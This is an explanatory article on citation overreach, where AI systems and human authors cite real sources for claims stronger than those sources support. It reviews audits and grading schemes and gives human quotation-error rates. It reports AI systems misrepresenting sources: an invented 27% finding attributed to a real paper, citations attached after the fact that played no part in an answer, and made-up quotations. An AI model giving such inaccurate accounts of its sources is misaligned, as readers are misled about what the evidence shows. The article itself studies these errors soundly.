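# Measuring when AI systems cite real sources for claims stronger than those sources support

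## How citing a source too strongly differs from inventing one

Overreach is citing a real, relevant source for a claim that is stronger, broader or more certain than the source supports. Suppose a survey finds that people who take vitamin D report fewer colds, and an AI system writes that vitamin D prevents colds, with a link to the survey. The survey is real and relevant, and the link works, but the survey does not show that vitamin D prevents colds. A survey of habits cannot separate the vitamin's effect from other differences between people who take it and people who don't.

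Human authors also cite real sources for claims stronger than those sources support. AI systems make this mistake along with a more notorious one, fabrication, which means citing sources that do not exist. The two need different checks, and one can nearly disappear while the other remains as common as before.

### Models, retrieval and citations

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, after being trained to do so on a very large body of text. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares it for lay readers to a far more advanced version of a phone's autocomplete. The comparison understates what current models can do, but it explains why an invented reference can look convincing. Author names, titles, journals and page numbers follow regular patterns, and a model can produce text that fits all of them even when no such paper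 exists.

Many systems that cite sources now search for them first, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this method as having two parts: a retriever finds documents relevant to the question, and a generator, typically a language model, writes an answer from them, often with citations in the text. A deep research agent goes through many rounds of searching and reading before it writes a long report. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish such agents from search-augmented models, which run a single query. In their comparison, the search-augmented models supplied 3 to 24 links per question, while OpenAI's agent supplied about 41 and Google's about 113, which is more than most readers will open.

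A citation implies several things to a reader who hasn't opened the source. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, treat each reference as an implicit assertion that a verifiable source exists and that it supports the claim. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, add a further implication, that a reader who follows the marker will find where the sentence came from. A citation can meet some of these expectations and not others, so a figure for "citation accuracy" means little until one knows which of them the auditors checked.

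### Five checks, from cheap to costly

The checks form a ladder, and the cost of each rises with the amount of reading it takes.

| Check | What it takes | Error if the citation fails |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A search of databases by title and author | Fabrication |
| The link or reference leads to it | Opening the link and comparing the details | Dead link or wrong reference |
| The source is on topic | A look at the title and abstract | Irrelevant citation |
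| The source contains the content attributed to it | A search of the full text for the finding, number or quotation | Invented content |
| The source supports the claim at the strength stated | Close reading of the passage, its methods and its qualifications, against the wording of the claim | Overreach |

An auditor who works down the table can stop at the first failure, since a source that does not exist cannot be on topic. A citation can therefore overreach only if it has passed the four easier checks.

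Published schemes cover the same failures in fewer steps. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a bibliographic layer, which includes fabricated references, from a content layer, which concerns whether the citing text represents a valid reference faithfully. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies three tests of rising difficulty to research reports by AI agents: whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether the page supports the facts in the sentence. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% of the citations passed the third test. A citation scores zero on that test if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't contain it, or leaves the judge uncertain, so the remaining 52% is an unknown mixture of invented content, overstatement and plain error.

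A careless count can mistake failures of the topic check for overreach. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI answer that cited the wrong paper without exaggerating anything. The answer stated that a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, which was roughly correct, and it named the right trial. But it cited a genuine identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, that belonged to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

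### One hundred citations at NeurIPS 2025

NeurIPS is among the most prestigious conferences in AI research. After its 2025 meeting, GPTZero, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers for references it could not trace. Three to five expert reviewers had already read each paper. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 of these references and explains why each one failed the check. (The page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another.) One reference had "John Smith and Jane Doe" as its authors and a web address that led nowhere. Another listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

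Ansari sorted the hundred citations by hand. Sixty-six had no overlap with any real work, twenty-seven mixed real and false details, and four carried a working identifier that belonged to a different paper. Ansari was the only coder, so the counts are rough. The list also goes slightly beyond strict fabrication. One citation omits two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference, but a reader could still use it to find the real paper, which is about a reasoning test called MuSR.

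The NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, in a statement reproduced in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. Ansari argues that such errors are not harmless, because references exist so that readers can verify claims and trace them back. The board is right in the narrow sense that a claim with a fabricated reference lacks visible support but may still be true.

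The hundred cases are good evidence that reviewers rarely look references up, but they don't show whether the thousands of genuine references in the same proceedings are cited accurately. Ansari lists as a limitation that the method would not detect a citation that looks correct but subtly misrepresents its source.

### A finding that was never in the paper

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a research paper. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the error came to light only because Illingworth had written the paper. Illingworth and Kirsten Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, and analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. The study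 was qualitative and did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

The summary attributed invented content to a real source rather than exaggerating what the paper says, so it fails the fourth check, not the fifth. One way to tell the two errors apart is to weaken the sentence and see whether it ever matches the source. "Vitamin D prevents colds" becomes acceptable once it reads "people who take vitamin D report fewer colds". The poetry sentence can't be fixed this way, because even "poetry may slightly improve some people's memory" has no basis in the paper.

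He and colleagues draw the line in much the same place. Their label for overreach applies only if the source clearly supports at least one proposition in the claim. If the source covers a related topic and the proposition is missing from it, they use a different label and count a major error, whereas overreach counts as minor. (Whether "prevents" in place of "goes with" is a minor error in a medical text is open to doubt.)

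Some sentences are hard to classify as either overstatement or invention. If the workshops had tested memory and found a modest gain, "27%" would have been an invented number attached to a real finding. An auditor must then split the sentence into parts or adopt a rule like the one used by He and colleagues, where the most serious error decides the label.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses "fabricated" for invented content, meaning claims that are absent from a real, accessible page. Its figures therefore measure a different error from the NeurIPS count.

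### Citations that played no part in the answer

The ladder doesn't cover unfaithful citations, because their fault is in how the model produced the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its training alone and then attach a retrieved document that happens to contain the same fact. This citation would pass all five checks even though the document had no effect on the answer.

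Khan and Bhuyan tested a small open model by pasting a few words of its own answers into passages it had not cited. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the model switched roughly one citation in seven to the altered passage.

Overreach can occur with or without this fault. A model may draw on a passage but overstate it, so that the passage shaped the sentence but does not support it. Reading the source will reveal the overstatement, but it cannot reveal the fault in the Berlin case, where source and sentence agree. Support and faithfulness therefore need separate audits.

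### Why lookup finds one error and reading the other

Detecting a fabricated reference does not require understanding the claim it is cited for. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references from biomedical papers using software that did not need the sentences the references were supposed to support. The software fetched the database record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. After filtering out mismatches caused by formatting slips, it searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a title as a fabrication if it was absent from all four. It counted 4,046 fabrications, or about one in 24,000 references. In a masked check of 500 entries, three reviewers found that about nine in ten of the software's verdicts were right, but the study's design gave no estimate of how many fabrications the software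 missed.

Checking references by lookup also produces errors. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five reference-checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. A person can correct these mistakes by comparing each flagged reference's title, authors and venue with the bibliographic record.

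Such a tool cannot detect overreach, because the source is real and the vitamin D survey would match its database entry. A checker has to work out what the sentence asserts, find the relevant passages in the source, and judge whether the study's design and qualifications justify the wording. Even the first step is difficult. He et al. point out that a citing sentence often joins several propositions, and that writers surround the part the citation covers with their own examples and generalisations. A checker that tests the whole sentence against the source will therefore report false errors.

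Whether a source supports a claim is also a matter of degree, while whether it exists is not. A source may justify "is associated with" and fall well short of "eliminates", and careful readers may disagree about "reduces". Jeong audited 4,863 citations by three AI agents working on unsolved biomedical questions. A model given titles and abstracts classified 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting their claims, and a model from another developer classified 10.6% that way. The first model also rated some citations as partial support, a share Jeong gives as 28.1% in the text and 46.7% in the results table, where the row adds up to 100. Counting partial support as failure raises the 15.9% to 44% or 63%, a much larger change than switching models made. Some of those partial cases, however, may be sound claims that are supported in the full text but not in the abstract.

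Seo and colleagues used a five-level scale because they expected distortions to fall between full support and none, for instance when a claim omits a critical qualifier. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% were rated at the two lowest levels and few in the middle, which is some evidence against a smooth gradation in practice. However, all the ratings came from one small model, gpt-4o-mini. It agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 200, but its ratings may still be skewed towards the ends of the scale.

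### Why a fall in fabrication is no evidence about overreach

Fabrication has become rare in some settings. Jeong's agents, which had ten biomedical search tools, invented 0.7% of their citations. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 13 language models invented between 14% and 95% of theirs. The tasks and models differ, so these figures do not show how much search helps, but Wallat and colleagues also associate invented titles and broken links with models that have no retrieval. Illingworth's impression, as one user, is that references to nonexistent work have "pretty much stopped" and that the usual fault now is overclaiming, such as presenting a correlation as a cause.

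In the published literature, by contrast, fabricated references are becoming more common. Topaz and colleagues found at least one in one in 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. They name commercial "paper mills" and deliberate misconduct as possible causes alongside careless use of AI.

Neither trend is evidence about overreach, because a fabricated reference can be removed without changing the claim it was attached to. Rao and colleagues, for example, gave models a short program that tests whether a link is live but returns nothing about the page's contents. With it, the share of GPT-5.1's links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

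The number of overreaching citations can rise as fabrication falls, because only a real source can be overstated. Suppose 40 of 100 citations are fabricated and one in five of the 60 real ones overreaches, giving 12 overreaching citations. If real sources replace the 40 fabricated ones and one in five real citations still overreaches, the number rises to 20. Overreach has then risen from 12% to 20% of all citations, but its share of real citations has not changed. A published rate is hard to interpret unless readers are told whether the denominator is all citations or only real ones.

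## Grading how far a claim exceeds its source

After confirming that a source is real and on topic, an auditor still has to decide how far the citing sentence goes beyond it. Two auditors will seldom agree on this without written rules, and a hypothetical study shows what those rules have to cover. During exam week, researchers ask 80 first-year students at one university how long they slept the night before and how well they can concentrate. The study is cross-sectional, meaning it measures everything at one point in time. Students who slept longer report slightly better concentration. The correlation is 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.43. In their discussion, the researchers add that they think universities should start lectures later.

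A sentence can overstate its source in several respects at once. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) divides a scientific claim into four parts, written Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*): a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which it applies, and a modal status such as "possible" or "demonstrated". For example, the hypothesis that sleep aids concentration can stay fixed while its strength, boundary and modal status change. Auditing citations requires a finer division, because "strength" combines the kind of relation with its size, and the formula doesn't record whose opinion a claim is.

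### What to look for in the source

It is easy to miss when a claim covers a wider population than its source studied, because a plain plural noun is enough to widen it. "Students who sleep longer concentrate better" covers students everywhere, at any time of year. The annotator needs to check the methods section for who took part, how many, where and when. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, give a case in which a finding about fathers and adolescents became one about "parents" and "kids". Claims based on animal studies need the same check. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, had coders mark a statement about an animal study as implicitly human if it mentioned, for example, "a pregnant mother's stress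 level".

To grade a causal claim, the annotator needs to know the study's design, especially whether the researchers assigned the treatment or only observed it. The sleep study, like the vitamin D survey, was observational, so worry about exams may have harmed both the students' sleep and their concentration. The claim's verb also matters. Sumner and colleagues rated causal wording on a seven-step scale. The two lowest steps are no statement at all and a statement that no relation exists. In the five steps above these, drinking wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it and "increases" it. Coders rate the source and the claim on the same scale and compare the ratings. *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, has a longer word list, which classes terms such as "risk factor" and "higher" as non-causal, "influences" and "reduces"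 as causal, and "may" and "could" as qualifiers.

Comparing wording alone can flag claims that are justified and miss claims that are too strong, though. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* (Wang, Wei and Labrecque, 2026) rates statements in diabetes guidelines against the studies they cite. One guideline reported that a randomised trial had found higher quit rates when diabetes clinics offered help to stop smoking. The trial's researchers had written only that the programme "was associated with" quitting, so the guideline's sentence counted as a jump in causal language, even though random assignment justifies a causal verb. Conversely, if the sleep survey's researchers had written "sleep improves concentration", an AI system repeating them would match their wording and still claim more than a survey can show. If support means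 that a careful reader would accept the claim on the strength of the source, the study's design has to count for more than the verb its researchers chose. Wang and colleagues accept that some jumps are justified and that their ratings can't identify which ones.

Claims that overstate certainty usually do so with words such as "proves" or "will". The annotator compares these words with the source's hedges, sample size, confidence interval and stated limitations. An interval that almost touches zero, as in the sleep study, is a good reason to write "suggests".

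To check the size of an effect, the annotator finds the reported number and works out what it measures. A correlation of 0.23 means that sleep accounts for about 5% of the variation in the students' answers, which does not support the word "greatly". A claim can also be more exact than its source. Wang and colleagues found a guideline that set a weight-loss goal of 5–7%, although the cited research had shown only that losing weight helps, without identifying a best amount.

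Comparisons and conditions tend to sit in subordinate phrases, and a summary can omit them and still read as complete. The annotator searches the source for phrases like "compared with", "among those who" and "only when", then checks whether the claim keeps each one. A drug that worked better than a placebo may not work better than the standard treatment, and "works better" doesn't specify which comparison was made. In the sleep study, a summary is most likely to omit the exam-week condition.

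For an opinion, the annotator has to find out who expressed it and whether they were reporting a result. The paper supports "Later lectures would help students concentrate" only as the researchers' view, because the survey didn't cover lecture times. Advice needs similar care because "students should sleep more" presupposes that sleep is the cause. Sumner and colleagues therefore coded advice separately, on four levels from none to explicit advice to the public. *The Calibration Turn* recommends checking what a sentence implies as well as what it states.

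### Five claims and their grades

The sentences below all cite the sleep study, and each claims more than the one above it. Someone has to define the five grades before grading starts. Here, a sentence gets a 1 if a careful reader would accept it as worded, and a 2 if it reports the finding correctly but leaves out a limit on it. It gets a 3 if it suggests something the study could not test, and a 4 if it asserts such a thing. It gets a 5 if it also exaggerates the effect or extends it to people quite unlike the participants.

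| Claim citing the study | What it adds to the study | Supported or not | Fully, partly or not | Five-point grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "In a survey of 80 first-year students at one university during exam week, those who had slept longer reported slightly better concentration." | Nothing | Supported | Fully | 1 |
| 2. "Students who sleep longer report slightly better concentration." | A wider population; exam week is gone | Not supported | Partly | 2 |
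| 3. "Longer sleep may improve students' concentration." | Also a cause, with a hedge; the students' opinion of their own concentration becomes a fact | Not supported | Partly | 3 |
| 4. "Longer sleep improves students' concentration." | Also more certainty | Not supported | Partly | 4 |
| 5. "Research proves that longer sleep greatly improves concentration." | Also everyone who isn't a student, a larger effect and still more certainty | Not supported | Partly | 5 |

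Annotators are most likely to disagree about the "may improve" sentence. Some will accept it because "may" commits the writer to very little. But the sentence would be just as true if the survey had never taken place, so the citation implies support that the survey can't provide. A grading scheme has to settle such cases in advance with an example, because otherwise each annotator will decide them independently.

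### What each scale loses

Labeling each claim as supported or not supported makes it easiest to calculate a rate, but it groups "students who sleep longer" with "research proves". It also leaves annotators to decide how strict to be. An annotator who accepts the missing "first-year" will count three failures in the table, and a stricter one will count four.

Agreement on such labels can be poor. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators judged claims from AI-written paragraphs against reference documents. Each annotator had at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field. Paired annotators gave the same label 72% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.30. It ranged from 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in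 the arts and humanities.

Adding a middle grade helps less than one might expect. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim partially overstated when the evidence supports some of its components and others go beyond it. Read literally, this definition covers four of the five sentences in the table, because even the "research proves" sentence correctly implies that sleep and concentration went together. Many annotators will still want to call that sentence unsupported, so the use of the middle grade depends on how much overstatement each annotator tolerates. In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, reviewers rated the causal language of academic studies in three categories. They chose the same category 47% of the time and came within one category of each other 93% of the time, but two people choosing evenly at random among three categories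 would come within one category 78% of the time.

Wang and colleagues got more information from a three-level scale by using it only to rate whether source and guideline matched in content ("not", "partially" or "completely aligned"). They rated causal strength on a separate scale. On strength alone, 31 of 114 causal statements made a stronger causal claim than every study cited for them. The number rose to 54 when the content also had to match.

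Finer scales do separate the five sentences. James and colleagues trained a model to score claims in machine-learning papers from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) against evidence in the same paper. To test the model, they reworded one finding, about how a language model's internal representations of text move during training, without changing the evidence. A version with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and one with "we formally prove" scored 0.85. Another version scored 0.2, partly because it left out the conditions under which the effect appears. A panel of models had assigned the scores in their dataset. To check those scores, two evaluators with PhD-level expertise each rated 30 claims from 1 to 5. Agreement between people and models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was a respectable 0.62, though the sample was small.

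A single number doesn't show the reason for the grade. A claim might get a 3 for a hedged causal verb or for describing a population much broader than the source's, and the two need different corrections. A single scale also ranks kinds of excess that have no natural order, which *The Calibration Turn* does not require of its components. Averages are doubtful as well, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

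It is sensible to mark each type of overreach separately and then add an overall grade, which requires a rule for combining several faults. One option, used by He and colleagues, is to go by the most serious error. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which grades conclusions drawn from many sources on a five-point SmoothScore, instead has its judge weigh each fault by its effect on the overall message.

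### Where annotators disagree

Annotators can still disagree when they mark each type separately. Wührl and colleagues paired about 800 findings from papers with reports of the same findings in news stories and tweets, and recruited crowdworkers with a degree in the relevant field or a close one. Agreement (kappa) was 0.21 on the type of causal relation and 0.20 on which version was more general. In pilot studies, annotators who labelled every type at once agreed even less, so the researchers gave each type its own task.

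Sumner and colleagues reached a mean kappa of 0.88. Their coders followed a detailed protocol and spent three to four hours on each set of paper, press release and news stories. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) reports an alpha of 0.67 for certainty ratings, after an hour of training and four pilot rounds with discussion. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but time and training probably explain part of the difference in agreement.

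Annotators disagree partly because readers interpret the same wording differently. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers how strongly common linking words imply a cause, and more than half thought "association" implied at least some causation. A writer who replaces "improves" with "is associated with" has therefore not removed the causal claim for every reader. Wang and colleagues, who specialise in causal inference, found it harder to agree on how strong a causal statement was than on whether it was causal at all. Disagreement of this size also adds error to any overreach rate, so an auditor would do well to keep both annotators' original labels after they settle a dispute.

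### Claims weaker than their source

A scheme that has labels only for exaggeration can't record when a sentence understates its source. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, compared the strength of the main claim in 663 press releases with that in the abstract of the corresponding paper. The press release was stronger in 144 cases, equal in 406 and weaker in 113. A scheme with only the labels "exaggerated" and "not exaggerated" would have counted those 113 as accurate.

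The lack of a label for understatement matters most when someone uses the measurement to improve a system. A model that put "may possibly" in front of every finding would score perfectly on overreach but give readers very little information. If the scale gives understatement negative grades, a model that overstates half its sources and understates the rest could average zero, the same score as an accurate model. Evaluations should therefore report the rates of overstatement and understatement separately.

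A claim that is weaker than its source can still be supported by it. "Some of the students who slept longer reported better concentration" leaves out information, but the sleep study supports it. "Researchers found no sign that sleep and concentration are related" sounds cautious but is false. The annotator should first decide whether the source supports the sentence, and only then whether the sentence is weaker than the source.

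### Lost attribution in answers for journalists

Grading schemes designed to catch fabrication can lack a category for claims that go further than their sources. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that attaches citations to its answers, in July and August 2025. Each tool was given a journalist's task, answering five questions from a collection of up to 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Nearly all the documents were news articles or legal documents. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments to a point-by-point query about particular court cases.

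One author read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and classified the errors using an existing taxonomy, with categories such as wrong numbers and wrong dates. Twelve answers contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Almost all the errors fell under "miscellaneous", because the usual problem was interpretation. In one pattern, which the paper calls attribution drift, an answer presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Hedging did not fix this, since a phrase like "is seen as" still omits who holds the view.

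The other main pattern was unsupported description of the documents, such as saying an article was "written for a general audience". Hagar and colleagues group both patterns under interpretive overreach, but a description with no basis in the document is closer to invented content. The errors also included several made-up quotations. The percentages are rough because the study used one annotator, one topic and 40 answers from products that are now more than a year old. The study is more useful for the check it adds to a grading scheme. When a source attributes a statement to a named speaker, the annotator should check whether the claim keeps that attribution.

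### Certainty as a stand-in for overreach

Grading a claim against its source is slow, which makes a score computed from the claim alone appealing. Abu Ahmad and colleagues treat overclaiming as a separate class of error from unverifiable claims and false references. They define it as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim, and give the example of a claim that cognitive behavioural therapy "eliminates all symptoms of depression". They found no dedicated measure of overclaiming, so they used certainty as a proxy.

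Pei and Jurgens developed a score for how certain a scientific finding sounds. They had people rate findings on a scale from 1 to 6 and trained a language model to predict the ratings. This improves on counting hedges, which correlated only 0.55 with the human ratings. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is plainly uncertain but contains no word from the standard hedge list. Pei and Jurgens also labelled six aspects of a finding that can be certain or uncertain: numbers, extent, probability, conditions, the authors' framing and suggestions for action.

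Abu Ahmad and colleagues had 18 models write short paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts. Models with extra training on scientific text scored slightly higher for certainty than general-purpose ones, with medians of 4.87 and 4.84. The scientific models also assigned lower probabilities to their own words, which the researchers interpret as confident language despite internal doubt. The difference in certainty is statistically reliable but tiny, and the averages of all 18 models lie between 4.75 and 4.91. The models wrote without access to any documents, so the score could not show that any sentence went beyond its source, and certain wording is appropriate for a well-established fact. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has fully validated certainty as a measure of overclaiming.

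Measuring certainty captures part of the problem. James and colleagues found that more overstated claims used more words such as "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly". But a claim can cover a wider population than its source without using such words. "Those who had slept longer reported slightly better concentration" and "students who sleep longer report slightly better concentration" use the same verb and the same "slightly", but the second extends a finding about 80 first-year students to students in general. A certainty score wouldn't be expected to reflect that change. "Longer sleep may improve students' concentration" goes even further beyond the study by suggesting a causal effect, yet its "may" should lower the score.

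The finding about fathers shows the same thing in real text. The paper reported with high certainty that fathers' conversations about weight were associated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The public version was that talking to kids about their weight "could" lead to eating disorders. This version is less certain, but it covers a broader population and presents a correlation as a possible cause.

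Measuring certainty and measuring generality can lead to opposite conclusions about whether news reports overstate research. Pei and Jurgens compared 6,586 findings in abstracts with their descriptions in the news and found the news versions less certain, which makes journalists look cautious if certainty is the only measure. Using a different sample, Wührl and colleagues found that 42.5% of news versions were more general than the finding in the paper.

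## Establishing how often human authors misreport their sources

If an AI system overstates one source in five, an auditor needs to know the human rate to tell whether the system does worse than human authors. Medical researchers have published estimates of that rate since 1985, when de Lacey and colleagues compared statements in major medical journals with the papers cited for them. Researchers in this field call it a quotation error when a reference does not support the statement it is attached to, whether or not the statement quotes any words. The term covers more than overreach, because it also includes references to papers on unrelated subjects.

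### How a quotation-error study works

Researchers usually pick a few journals in their own specialty and draw references at random from the articles' reference lists. They then read the cited papers and judge whether those papers support the statements that cite them. In the more careful studies, two specialists do this independently and then discuss their disagreements. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, conducted a meta-analysis of 28 such studies. They found evidence of random selection in 25 of them and of two or more independent raters in 15.

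Nearly all these studies grade errors as major or minor. In a major error, the source contradicts the statement, does not support it or is unrelated to it. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives the example of an article whose participants had blood lead levels "below that usually associated with renal insufficiency". The article cited a study of rats whose kidney problems had persisted after their blood lead returned to normal.

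A minor error leaves the gist of the source intact. De Lacey and colleagues found an article that mentioned "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Overgeneralisation usually counts as minor too, even though it claims more than the source supports. In another error graded as minor, an article stated that the level of retinol (vitamin A) in the blood had no association with cancer, although the cited study had looked only at breast cancer.

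Raters agree well overall. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which updates the same researchers' 2015 review, reports an average kappa of 0.73 across the seven studies that gave one. However, the only study in the 2015 review that gave a separate kappa for each of the two grades of error had a kappa of 0.26 for minor errors. Since many exaggerations count as minor, this research is probably least reliable on the errors closest to overreach.

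### Why the estimates fell from 25% to 17%

In 2015 Jergas and Baethge estimated from 28 studies that 25.4% of references had a quotation error (95% confidence interval 19.5% to 32.4%) and that 11.9% had a major one. At that rate, about six references in an article with 50 would not support the claims they are cited for at all. Two years later Mogull estimated the total rate at 14.5%, using 15 studies that covered mostly the same subjects.

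Part of the gap comes from secondary citations, where an author cites a review for a finding from an original study. Some researchers count these as errors, but Mogull removed them wherever the data allowed. Most of the gap arises because many studies divided the number of faulty statements by the number of references sampled, although an article often cites the same reference several times.

Suppose an article cites its ten references 16 times in all. A reviewer finds four faulty statements, three of which cite the same paper.

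| What the reviewer reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty statements as a share of statements | 4 ÷ 16 | 25% |
| Faulty statements per reference | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| References with at least one faulty statement | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

The errors are the same in all three rows. The 40% isn't a true percentage, because 16 faulty statements would give 160%. The difference can be just as large in real data. In one study of orthopaedic journals, researchers found 136 errors of content among 200 references, which the articles had cited 398 times. That is 68 errors per 100 references, or errors in 34.2% of the statements citing them.

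Mogull's 15 studies covered 3,337 references and found 804 errors, or 0.241 errors per reference. Ten of the studies didn't report the number of statements, so Mogull estimated it by multiplying their references by 1.66, the average number of statements per reference in four studies that reported both. This brought the total to 5,535 statements, for an error rate of 14.5% per statement.

This correction may go too far. In the ophthalmology study, for example, the researchers recorded a result only for the first statement that cited each reference, so multiplying the number of references by 1.66 adds statements that nobody graded. Mogull suspects a bias in the other direction, because four studies kept only the most serious error for each reference. That practice makes errors look more severe, but it also omits any other errors for the same reference, so dividing by all the statements makes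 the total error rate too low.

The 2025 meta-analysis covers 32,074 quotations from 46 studies published between 1984 and 2022. Baethge and Jergas switched to statements as the denominator and, where a study lacked that count, estimated it much as Mogull had. They found a total error rate of 16.9% (14.1% to 20.0%) and a major error rate of 8.0%. The average error rate was 12.7% in studies with an estimated denominator and 21.5% in the others. An overly strong correction would produce such a gap, though the two groups may also differ in other ways. Baethge and Jergas consider 16.9% more likely to be too low than too high.

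The two meta-analyses don't support the claim that medical authors have become more careful. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies with the new denominator, the 25.4% figure became 17.0%. They also tested for a trend across the whole period and found none.

Individual studies differ widely from the average. Baethge and Jergas give a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46%, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall. Error rates were 34.2% and 17.9% in two orthopaedic studies of articles from 2007–8 and 2009, even though both studies included two of the same journals. Mogull points out that each of those two journals had a similar rate in both studies, so the gap may come from the other journals sampled. Error rates fell only slightly as journals' impact factors rose, so prestige is a poor guide to accuracy.

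### How a distorted claim spreads

Random samples show how common quotation errors are, but not what happens when later authors build on them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one widely repeated claim through the literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up abnormally in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support or dispute it.

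Ten of the papers had the experimental data that mattered most to the dispute. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Three of the neglected papers, from independent laboratories, reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 of the 35 patients examined.

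A claim can also gain support without any new data when authors cite reviews and other papers that contain no original data. Greenberg calls this amplification. In the network, 95% of all citation chains ran through four review articles by a single research group.

Greenberg's third category, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this conversion of a hypothesis into a fact citation transmutation. Nine of the 37 citations for the claim about timing were dead ends, meaning that the cited paper contained nothing on the subject. In other cases authors reversed the meaning of the data. Three papers cited one study as confirming the main claim, although it found no β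 amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

An auditor who checks claim-citation pairs one at a time can catch only the inventions, such as transmutation, which overstates how certain the source is, and the dead end, which credits the source with content it doesn't contain. Citation bias and amplification are harder to detect because every sentence may be faithful to its reference. To find them, the auditor has to know which relevant papers the author left out.

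Greenberg's study shows how a weakly supported claim can come to look settled. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it covers a single claim, which Greenberg chose for its importance to patient care. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, and Greenberg accepts that people may reasonably interpret the same text differently.

A better-known case began in 1980, when Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. The data covered 39,946 inpatients, about a third of whom had received the drugs, according to Becker's 2017 *BMJ* editorial. The letter provided no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months for back pain or arthritis.

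In 2017 Leung and colleagues examined the 608 papers that had cited the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% cited it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital, so at least 53% did both. CBS News quotes one paper's claim that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". This claim is more certain than the letter and covers a broader population.

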